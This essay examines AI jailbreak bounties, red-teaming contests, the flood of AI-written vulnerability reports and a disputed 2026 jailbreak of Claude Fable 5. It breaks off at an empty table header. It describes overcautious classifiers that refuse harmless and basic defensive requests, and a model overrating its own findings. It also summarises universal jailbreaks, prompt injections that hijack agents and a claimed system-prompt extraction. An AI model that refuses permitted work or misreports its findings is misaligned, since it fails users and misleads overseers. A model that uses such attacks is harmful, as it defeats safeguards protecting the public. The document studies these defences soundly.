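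The ban may still have done some good, since a casual offender can no longer find a working jailbreak by browsing a large public forum. It is unclear whether that outweighs the lost warning, because there are no public figures on how many offenders used the forum or how closely the laboratories were reading it. The rule X introduced in January 2026 is harder to defend as a safety measure. It lets the company close the accounts of people who try to get around safeguards, which could discourage well-meaning people from reporting what they find there.

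### What the forums leave out

Serious attackers have good reason not to post their jailbreaks, because publishing one alerts the laboratory, which can then fix it. Discord users were already asking one another to keep quiet for this reason in 2023. A criminal who depends on a jailbreak for income, or a government hacking team that has spent weeks developing one, has far more to lose than those users did.

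Cybercrime forums don't fill this gap. Hughes and colleagues chose to study the ordinary cybercrime underground, not organised crime groups or hackers who work for governments. They also note that new kinds of attack rarely come from the forums, whose members mostly adapt tools and methods that others developed.

The most dangerous jailbreaks are therefore the least likely to appear in any of these collections. For example, the absence of discussion on Reddit or Discord about how to get help with a biological weapon is very weak evidence that nobody has found a way. An AI lab is more likely to catch someone who has through its own monitoring, or to find the weakness first by paying skilled people to look for it.

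## What paid contests and bounties have found

Paid contests come closest to an experiment on what outsiders can find. The organiser chooses the target, counts the attempts and checks each claimed success. The count includes failed attempts, which people who post jailbreaks on forums rarely mention, so the results give some idea of how much work it takes to find a weakness.

### Anthropic's public challenge

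In August 2024 Anthropic announced rewards of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). No technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic chose the participants, and over two months 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten, but the system refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

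From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by its classifiers. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards to check whether it was detailed enough to pass.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the results. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on them. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did so in the last two:

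- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working together, used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp used one that Anthropic called borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and part of the answer for the last.
- Valen Tagliabue, who was the first to finish, and Andres Aldana each used several jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

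Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total. It published their names but not their occupations, so it isn't clear whether any were amateurs.

The challenge was easier than real misuse in two ways. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas an offender would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated accounts that kept triggering them. The challenge was harder in other ways, since an offender has more than a week and may need the answer to only one question.

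The grader made few mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. With so few winners, a few errors could still have mattered, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped at the last level.

### Why the January 2026 result is hard to compare

In January 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of its newest classifiers in 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. This looks like a clear improvement on the one found in February 2025, but the two tests differed in several ways:

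- The February challenge was open to everyone, while the later test was part of a bounty programme that people had to apply to join.
- Participants in the later test spent less than half as much time on it.
- The February questions were about chemical weapons. The later ones also covered other weapons of mass destruction.
- The top reward rose from $20,000 to $35,000.
- Participants in the later test received old questions and their scoring guides to practise with, which probably made the task easier.
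- The classifiers were protecting a newer Claude model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper that reported the January result, allows a more informative comparison between four systems that Anthropic tested under similar rules. Anthropic counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to do this for all eight questions.

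| System tested | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but it also had the fewest attempts. Suppose it were no better than the previous generation. The expected numbers in 198,000 attempts would be:

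- High-risk jailbreaks = 13 × 198,000 ÷ 695,000 = 3.7
- Universal jailbreaks = 4 × 198,000 ÷ 695,000 = 1.1

If discoveries happened at random, testers would find no universal jailbreak in a test of this size about a third of the time (e^−1.1 ≈ 0.33), and at most one high-risk jailbreak about 12% of the time. Chance probably matters even more than these figures suggest, because one skilled person may make several of the discoveries. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence by itself that the final version is better. It may well be better, and its design also did better in Anthropic's automated tests on earlier attacks.

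Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic disclosed the experts' success in a footnote. Testers have since continued to find universal jailbreaks in leading companies' systems.

Short summaries can also leave out results. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, written for a wider audience, mentions one universal jailbreak of the first-generation classifiers. The technical paper reports four universal jailbreaks of its own version of that design.

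### How the scope of bounties has changed

OpenAI's bug bounty excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023, though the company asked people to report them through a separate form. TechTarget quoted OpenAI's explanation that safety problems in a model "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". There was some truth in this, since OpenAI's fix for popular jailbreaks later that year still let through many reworded versions. But the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks is a poor reason not to pay people for reporting them.

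In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic was offering bounties for universal jailbreaks. That month, OpenAI (2025) opened a bounty for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI soon ran another for GPT-5. The main jailbreak bounties since 2024 are:

| Opened | Target | Who could take part | Top reward |
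| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2024 | Anthropic's unreleased classifiers | Invited researchers | $15,000 |
| February 2025 | Anthropic's public challenge | Anyone | $20,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's updated classifiers | Invited researchers | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Vetted applicants | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Vetted applicants | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Vetted applicants | $25,000 |
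| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Vetted applicants | $50,000 |

The last of these is a continuing private programme. OpenAI (2026) said the programme would cover GPT-5.6 and later models, whereas each earlier bounty covered one model for a limited time. A continuing programme suits early warning better because someone who discovers a jailbreak can report it at any time.

In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts reports of attackers hijacking a user's AI agent, agents taking harmful actions, and people evading account bans. It excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine.

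Google similarly limits what it pays for. Its AI bounty of October 2025 pays up to $20,000 but excludes jailbreaks, which Google still encourages people to report, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful answers that are already available online.

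Anthropic splits reports among several channels. Its public bounty covers software flaws but not jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate address. Its private bounty pays for universal jailbreaks and often covers safeguards that Anthropic has not released. When the safeguards are unreleased, the company can learn of a jailbreak before offenders do, since nobody outside the test can use the system yet.

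On 22 May 2025 Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks already on social media or forums that could elicit information about biological threats (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). This gives people one place to send jailbreaks that would otherwise stay scattered across screenshots and Discord servers. People who read forums can report jailbreaks they didn't write. Anthropic did not explicitly promise to pay for these reports.

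### Contests that cover several companies

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests in which participants attack models from many developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sponsored one in March and April 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The contest's $171,800 prize pool rewarded participants for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025).

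Participants in a later Gray Swan contest tried to take over AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 67,634 submissions against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the submissions, about one in eight, succeeded. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants wouldn't favour particular models.

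This success rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's single high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The agent contest counted one hijacking as a success, while Anthropic required the same jailbreak to work on at least six questions about weapons. The contest's organisers removed only exact copies of an attack on the same task and model. Reworded versions would have counted separately, so there were probably far fewer than 8,648 distinct weaknesses.

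Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contests like these could warn laboratories early about attacks that work on several companies' models, which a bounty limited to one company's products may miss.

### What OpenAI has published

Anthropic has published results from several of its tests. The 13 high-risk jailbreaks of its previous generation of classifiers probably came from the May 2025 bounty, which used the same Claude model. OpenAI has disclosed less about its biology bounties. When it announced the continuing programme in July 2026, it didn't say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

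OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released the same day, describes tests by hired experts instead. Four private firms spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all their findings before launch. AISI also tested the system in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyberattack tasks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

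AISI's staff could read the internal reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor and see its verdicts immediately. Real attackers could do neither, so the staff's speed is a poor guide to how long a criminal would need. But it suggests that skilled people with good access can find weaknesses quickly, and that a bounty with no winner may have attracted too few of them.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. As these searches improve, a valid outside report adds less, because the lab is more likely to have already found the same weakness.

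### Money and public credit

Anthropic's $55,000 in prizes for the February challenge came to about $15 per hour participants spent on it, though most participants earned nothing. Money can't explain why the first participants joined, because Anthropic announced the prizes two days after the challenge began. The winners all finished after the announcement, so it isn't possible to tell whether they would have kept going without the money.

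Reports of software flaws can pay more than the $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. In November 2026 OpenAI added bonuses that can bring its top payment for software flaws to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The maximum before bonuses stayed at $100,000, which only exceptional discoveries earn. Ordinary critical flaws in its main products earn less than the biology jailbreak, at up to $30,000 before bonuses.

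The chance of being paid matters as much as the size of the prize. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), only the first person whose jailbreak cleared all five questions was guaranteed $25,000. Suppose a hunter expects to spend 40 hours on the task with a 1 in 20 chance of success, and thinks somebody else will get there first half the time:

- Expected reward = $25,000 × 1/20 × 1/2 = $625
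- Expected reward per hour = $625 ÷ 40 = about $16

An experienced security researcher could probably earn more from other work, so the bounty would mainly attract people who also enjoy the task or want recognition. Anthropic credited the February winners publicly. OpenAI's biology bounties offer less public credit because their confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A hobbyist who wants an audience might prefer to attack the public version of the model and post the result.

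### Paying only for complete success

Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic's first test counted only universal jailbreaks, those that worked on every question. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. This is a good objection, since an offender may need only one answer. Such a strict rule can also delay warnings, because someone whose jailbreak works on four questions out of five has a reason to spend weeks on the fifth before reporting it.

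Companies have a reason to pay more for universal jailbreaks. Narrow ones are less dangerous and far more numerous, so paying for all of them would cost more and fill the review queue. Anthropic later paid according to how many questions a jailbreak got the model to answer, but it then cut the rewards for narrower jailbreaks to encourage people to look for universal ones. OpenAI may pay for partial success at its discretion.

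Rules on duplicate reports create a different problem. In its public software bounty, Anthropic pays only for the first complete report of a flaw, and Google doesn't pay for problems it already knows about. This encourages people to report quickly, but a finder usually can't check whether the company already knew about the problem. These rules also discourage repeat reports, which can be useful to a laboratory. If five strangers report the same jailbreak in a week, it is probably easy to find or already spreading.

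### Vetting and confidentiality

Most jailbreak bounties admit only people with relevant experience. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and invites people it already trusts. This screening excludes some newcomers who could contribute. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues contributed by trying approaches missing from public jailbreaks.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises AI companies for making their bounties too narrow and too secretive. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six reports when the essay appeared, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The essay's preferred explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. But too few people may have known about the bounty, or OpenAI may have rejected reports to save money.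 Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts and rejects.

The essay also objects to OpenAI's requirement that an attack work at least half the time. In OpenAI's announcement, this rule applies only to attacks that hijack a user's agent, and terms quoted in the essay allow less reliable attacks if the harm is serious. The objection is still reasonable for hijacking. An attack that works one time in 20 would not qualify, but an offender who sent it to 1,000 agents could expect to take over about 50.

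The essay recommends publishing examples of accepted and rejected reports, and giving newcomers a test environment where they can show their ability without seeing anything sensitive. It also suggests that companies study whether their bounties help. These changes would bring in more applicants, and with them more poor reports. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reported that Google had already frozen its open-source software bounty amid a flood of AI-written reports.

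Companies have given reasons for these restrictions. Anthropic said that inviting participants lets it give them prompt feedback. It asks people who find software flaws to wait for written confirmation before disclosing anything, so that publication doesn't harm customers or others. The case for secrecy is stronger for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological weapons.

These reasons justify keeping the jailbreak and the model's answers secret, but they don't explain withholding how many people took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. Anthropic has published such figures without revealing a working jailbreak, and OpenAI could do the same.

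### Why bounties rarely reveal misuse

Participants in a bounty look for weaknesses in a target the company has chosen. If OpenAI asks five questions about biology, participants have little reason to look for new ways to run scams. A biology bounty would not have revealed the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in autumn 2026, however many people took part.

None of these bounties promises a reward for reporting observed misuse. An analyst who discovers that criminals are reselling access to a model may help the laboratory more than someone who finds another jailbreak, but has no flaw to submit. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty comes closest, because it pays for ways of evading account bans, which offenders might already be using. The finder still has to demonstrate the weakness, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

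Paying people to report AI misuse they have seen would be difficult because the reports are hard to confirm and an offender could stage misuse to collect the payment. Anthropic would face the same problem if it offered rewards for jailbreaks found on public forums, since people could post a jailbreak under one name and report it under another.

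## When AI-written reports flood the queue

A bounty or a reporting address is only useful if somebody has time to check the reports. Writing a convincing account of a software flaw used to take hours, so most people who had found nothing didn't bother. AI models have removed most of that work. Several organisations that receive reports of software flaws have described how this affected their queues. Few of these reports concern AI misuse, but a laboratory that asks the public for misuse reports should expect similar problems.

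### Invented reports at curl

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and practically every phone, car and games console contains it. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads its small team of maintainers. He writes often and frankly about the security reports they receive.

In a 2025 social media post, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports in the first six years of curl's bug bounty. Of these, 78 described real vulnerabilities and 104 described bugs that didn't affect security. He had marked only 11 as "AI slop", meaning machine-written reports of flaws that don't exist.

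Invented reports then became much more common. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, analyzed one for network engineers. The sender had attributed the problem to a function that curl does not contain and described a crash and debugging session that never happened. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his weekly email that the curl team received twelve submissions through HackerOne in one week of December 2025 and confirmed none of them. In a talk early in 2026, he estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were invented but said the exact rate was hard to assess.

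The maintainers tried banning people who sent such reports, but a banned person could open a new account the next day, according to the Linux news site LWN. Public shaming worked a little better. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne, hoping that people would stop sending false reports on the chance of being paid. Stenberg (2026) wrote on 12 February that the number of reports had fallen, though some invented ones still reached the new inbox. Because curl changed platforms on the same day, the fall can't be attributed to the end of payments alone.

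### Accurate reports in larger numbers

curl went back to HackerOne in March 2026, without the bounty, and found that the reports had changed. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote in April that invented reports were no longer a problem and that the share of real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15–16%. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Better AI models are the likeliest reason for the improvement. Ending the bounty may have helped too, but the two changes came too close together to separate.

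In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) said in October that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that AI had played some part in every one. He no longer calls them slop, because they are typically correct, though far too long. Their main weakness is that AI models are bad at distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. Many reports describe a strange combination of settings that makes curl misbehave but that real applications are unlikely to use.

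At curl's request, it was added to OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's service for scanning important open-source software, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 reports at once. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

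| Reports to curl | Number | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Invented or completely wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First six years of the bounty | 520 | 15% | 20% | 2% marked as AI slop |
| 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15–16% in spring | About 43% before November | Very few since spring |
| Anthropic's batch, November 2026 | 45 | 11% | 80% | 2% |

In Anthropic's batch, 91% of the reports identified something worth fixing and 11% identified a vulnerability, so the batch's precision depends on which of these counts as a correct report. The maintainers had also raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure.

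Correct reports take longer to handle than invented ones. A maintainer can search the code for a function and see that it isn't there, but a plausible report takes hours or days to assess, Stenberg told the network engineers. Stenberg (2026) wrote that about ten a day were arriving in late October. If each took three hours, assessment alone would fill the working day of nearly four people.

The AI-written reports also included one on the most serious curl flaw in three years, and a rule against such reports could have kept it out. Luna Tong of Anthropic found the flaw with OSS-Scanner before curl joined the programme. It could let a malicious server run code on a computer uploading a file to it, though Stenberg thinks an attack would rarely succeed. curl released its next version a few weeks early to fix the flaw.

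Skilled people who use AI have supplied many of the other good reports. *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that engineers at the security company Aisle found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl in about a year, more than any other group or individual ever has. The company says AI lowered the quality of the typical report to curl but raised the quality of the best ones (AISLE). That explanation fits the winter of 2025–26 well, but it fits the months since less well because the typical report has improved too.

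### Why a better ratio can mean more work

Microsoft's figures show the same pattern on a much larger scale. In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026), who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, recounts them from a conference talk by Joe Miller about Microsoft's queue. Ellis reports that submissions had risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and that an engineer spends at least an hour showing that a reported issue doesn't exist. The share of reports with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and since fallen to 24%.

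The empty reports alone therefore require a sizeable team, assuming that a full-time engineer works 160 hours a month:

- Empty reports = 10,000 × 24% = 2,400 a month
- Time to dismiss them = 2,400 × 1 hour = 2,400 hours
- Full-time engineers = 2,400 ÷ 160 = 15

At a tenth of the volume, or 1,000 reports a month, the work would take only 1.5 engineers if 24% of reports were empty, and 2.6 at the 42% peak. To keep the workload constant while submissions rose tenfold, Microsoft would have had to cut the empty share from 42% to about 4%.

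Fifteen is a minimum, because an engineer needs at least an hour and the other 7,600 reports also need attention. A manager who looked only at the percentage would think the problem was nearly half solved.

AI-written reports cost far less to produce than to review. In his talk, Stenberg quoted an example from the security company Contrast Security: an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. A company that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the review, which gives it a reason to stop scanning, while someone who scans another company's software and submits the results pays only for the scan.

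### Google's freeze

Google tried asking for more evidence before it closed part of its open-source bounty. In March 2026 it began to require stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). The article says Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions, but the Google statement it quotes sets a standard of proof that an AI-written report could meet.

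*Az AI slop teljesen felborítja a bug bounty gazdaságtanát*, from the Hungarian technology site HWSW, reports that Google required the stricter proof for the two top tiers of projects and stopped paying for product flaws in the two lower ones. Google had found that some reports described attacks that couldn't happen, and others described real bugs that didn't matter for security, apparently in the hope of payment.

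These measures soon proved inadequate. From 1 October the bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, and HWSW reports that the pause will last until early 2027. Automated submissions had risen sharply. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) says that Google considered many of them invalid, and HWSW says the great majority were. A rule that requires proof saves little time if staff still have to open each report to check that the proof is there and works.

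The Internet Bug Bounty stopped before Google did. It had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012 and had paused submissions by early April, according to CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

### The flaw that Apple's limit kept out

In June 2026 Apple limited how many reports a researcher could have open at once and added a 30-day cooling-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers could ask for a higher limit. Apple said it made the changes because real reports were getting lost among a large number of poor ones from amateurs who used AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026).

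Bynario, a seven-person security company in Milan, soon reached the limit. It had filed 13 reports in 2025 and early 2026, according to Bitdefender, but with ChatGPT's help it identified more than 50 possible flaws in Apple's Mac operating system in three weeks. One could give an attacker full control of a Mac. When Bynario tried to report it, Apple's portal blocked the submission.

Apple's limit on open bug reports kept the report of this macOS flaw out of the queue, though the title of Leong (2026), *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, gives the impression that poor reports had buried it. The $200,000 is the top of a black-market estimate by Bynario's chief executive, who had an obvious interest in the flaw seeming valuable. The attack also worked only if an old type of password login was switched on, according to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty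 Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*.

The delay was short. Apple contacted Bynario, investigated, and fixed the flaw on 27 July, about a week before the case became widely known. A timeline in Calif's *No Country for Old Passwords* credits Bynario "and others" with the report, so Apple might have learned of the flaw without Bynario. It also mentions a researcher who found a related bug and never told Apple.

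The case is still a good argument against a simple cap. Bynario's less important reports had used up its quota, and the portal had no way to put the serious one first. Letting a researcher withdraw or postpone a minor report to make room for an urgent one would keep the limit and remove most of the danger.

### Restricting who can report

Many organisations now favour people with a good record and restrict everyone else. Ellis accepts these restrictions as a way to buy time but calls them a Band-Aid. He argues that "If someone finds a vulnerability, they've found a vulnerability", and that the risk exists whoever reports it. If an organisation turns the person away because its staff are too busy, the flaw remains.

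He also argues that dismissing a real report does much more harm than checking an empty one. Checking an empty report wastes an hour. Dismissing a real one misses the flaw and may drive away the researcher, who learns that reporting isn't worth the effort. The next person to find the flaw may not report it. Bugcrowd therefore built its queues to give every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks this principle is right, but it depended on plausible false reports being rare.

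PhishTank's records support his point about newcomers, since more than half of the links from people who reported only once were valid. But those records come from 2007, when inventing a report took some effort. Today's first-time reporters may be much less accurate.

Reputation is also a poor way to control volume. In early September, most of curl's long queue came from Aisle, its most trusted source, according to Stenberg (2026). A gate can also be easy to evade, because someone with ten accounts gets ten times the quota. A milder version would limit newcomers to one open report at a time until one proved valid, except for urgent dangers. Ellis would rather help people write better reports, through education and better tools, and fix how organisations process them.

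### Deposits and smaller rewards

A refundable deposit would make a careless report expensive again. Suppose that a valid report earns $500 and that the company keeps a $20 deposit if the report is invalid:

- Someone whose reports are right 2% of the time: $500 × 2% − $20 × 98% = a loss of $9.60 per report
- Someone whose reports are right half the time: $500 × 50% − $20 × 50% = a gain of $240 per report

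The deposit would deter the first person and hardly affect the second. But it would also deter teenagers without a bank card, people who need to stay anonymous, and anyone who isn't sure what they have found. The company would profit from every rejection, so researchers would have reason to distrust its verdicts. Most misuse reporting offers no reward, so a deposit there would charge people for helping.

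Lower rewards discourage people from submitting speculative reports, and no one has to pay to submit. SecurityWeek reported that Google has cut many of its rewards for flaws in the Chrome browser, some by 90%. Google kept the top prize at $250,000 and still expected to pay more in total in 2026. The change moves money from minor flaws to serious ones, but newcomers often start with minor flaws, so there may be fewer experienced hunters later.

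curl continued to receive excellent reports after it stopped paying. That may be hard to copy, because finding a flaw in such widely used software brings recognition of its own.

### Requiring proof and sorting by machine

Requiring reporters to reproduce a flaw works best when the recipient's computers run the test. The invented report that Stenberg dissected contained a fake crash, so a written description or a screenshot proves little. If reporters must supply a program that triggers the flaw in a sealed test environment, a machine can run it and reject the report if the flaw doesn't appear, before anyone reads it.

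This would stop many invented reports but few trivial ones. Stenberg says a working demonstration used to be a difficult part of the job and now takes "just a prompt or two". Anthropic's 45 reports came with programs to reproduce the problems, yet only five described vulnerabilities. Some real flaws are also hard to reproduce because they depend on rare timing or on equipment the reporter doesn't own.

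AI models can help staff by grouping duplicates and shortening long reports, but they are less reliable at deciding what matters. When someone scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026, the results listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the curl team agreed with one (Stenberg). A model that rates its own findings too highly may do the same when sorting other people's reports.

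Even an accurate filter would discard many real reports at Microsoft's volume. Suppose that it removed 90% of the empty reports and wrongly removed 5% of the others:

- Hours saved = 2,400 × 90% × 1 hour = 2,160 a month
- Real reports lost = 7,600 × 5% = 380 a month

The filter would save the work of more than 13 engineers, but the 380 could include the worst flaw of the year. It would be safer to use the filter to set the order in which people read reports, and to have it reject only those that fail a mechanical test.

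### Closing the queue or opening it to everyone

curl has also tried two more drastic measures. It accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg described the maintainers' relief within days. They had feared an avalanche when they reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026). The rest did the team good, though by October reports were arriving faster than ever. It also carried a risk. One person emailed Stenberg a report during the break, and he ignored it.

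Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly and only more serious ones privately. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) hopes that outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, but acknowledges that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. That is a reasonable trade for minor flaws, since more than 90% of recent submissions were below high severity. By Stenberg's update of 14 November, curl had received more than 50 public reports, but it is too early to tell whether enough people will help.

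### What this means for reports of AI misuse

An AI laboratory probably could not copy curl's month off, because offenders would keep using its models. Publishing minor reports is also harder for a laboratory, because a jailbreak report contains the attack.

The other remedies suit jailbreaks fairly well, because a laboratory can run each prompt automatically and group near-identical submissions before anyone reads them. This removes invented reports, but the laboratory must still decide which working jailbreaks are important, much as curl must now do with bugs. A jailbreak that produces facts anyone could find with a search engine is like one of curl's ordinary bugs, and AI tools could generate thousands of such jailbreaks. Google directs jailbreak reports to the reporting tools inside its products, according to SecurityWeek.

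Sightings of misuse are much more vulnerable to a flood because reviewers can't check them by reproducing what was reported. An AI model can write a believable account of a scam in seconds and illustrate it with fake screenshots. The closest substitute for reproduction is to have a script search the laboratory's usage records for a detail from the report, such as a web domain or the exact text of a message. Any report with a match could go to the front of the queue, but a report shouldn't be rejected because the search finds nothing, since the offender may have used another company's model.

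Many victims won't have any of these details. A laboratory could put their reports in a slower queue and have staff read a random sample each week. If 2,000 reports were waiting and staff found two real sightings in a sample of 100, the whole queue would contain about 40. The laboratory could use this rough estimate to judge whether its sorting was missing enough real sightings to justify more staff.

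Sampling would also help if someone flooded the queue on purpose. An offender who expects a victim to complain could, with almost no effort, send hundreds of false sightings that resemble the true one. A laboratory that saw only the rising number of false reports might tighten its rules for newcomers, who would probably include the victim.

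## How one jailbreak report took a model offline, and how such reports can be scored

Receiving too many reports makes people slow to act, but they can also act too quickly. In June 2026, US officials took less than a day to act on a report that researchers had bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model. Their order led Anthropic to shut the model down for every user, and it stayed offline for almost three weeks.

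The researchers worked for Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They were not volunteers, but the case is relevant here because it shows how a government handles an outside claim about a jailbreak without an agreed way to judge its severity.

### The release and Pliny's claims

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers detect a request that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, an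 older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless or borderline answers. The margin also makes the model less useful to ordinary users. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers joked online on launch day that Fable 5 refused basic defensive tasks.

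Anthropic said when it launched Fable 5 that it probably couldn't make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak of the model for single exchanges within hours, and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes this from Anthropic's documentation. Anthropic maintained that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, so the institute's presumably wasn't universal.

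Soon after the release, Pliny, the jailbreaker who founded the BASI server, announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5. Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what they said was the model's system prompt.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. Anthropic said Pliny had coaxed the model past its own refusals, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst dangers. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Its review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material.

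Outsiders with the screenshots could check part of this denial by searching online to see whether the information was already public. But only Anthropic's records can show which model wrote an answer, and Pliny may have received some answers from Opus 4.8 without realising it. The system prompt matters little, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

Much of the disagreement was about the word "jailbreak". In the ordinary sense, it was a jailbreak if Pliny got Fable 5 to answer a request it had refused, even if the answer was harmless. Anthropic used the word more narrowly, for a bypass of the classifiers that gives real help with a serious attack. Readers could easily miss the difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on a widely read security blog, reported without qualification that someone had bypassed the restriction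 on cyberattacks.

### Amazon's report reaches the White House

The report that led to the shutdown came from Amazon. The table combines the hour-by-hour account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) with Anthropic's dates. All times are US Eastern.

| Date and time in 2026 | Event |
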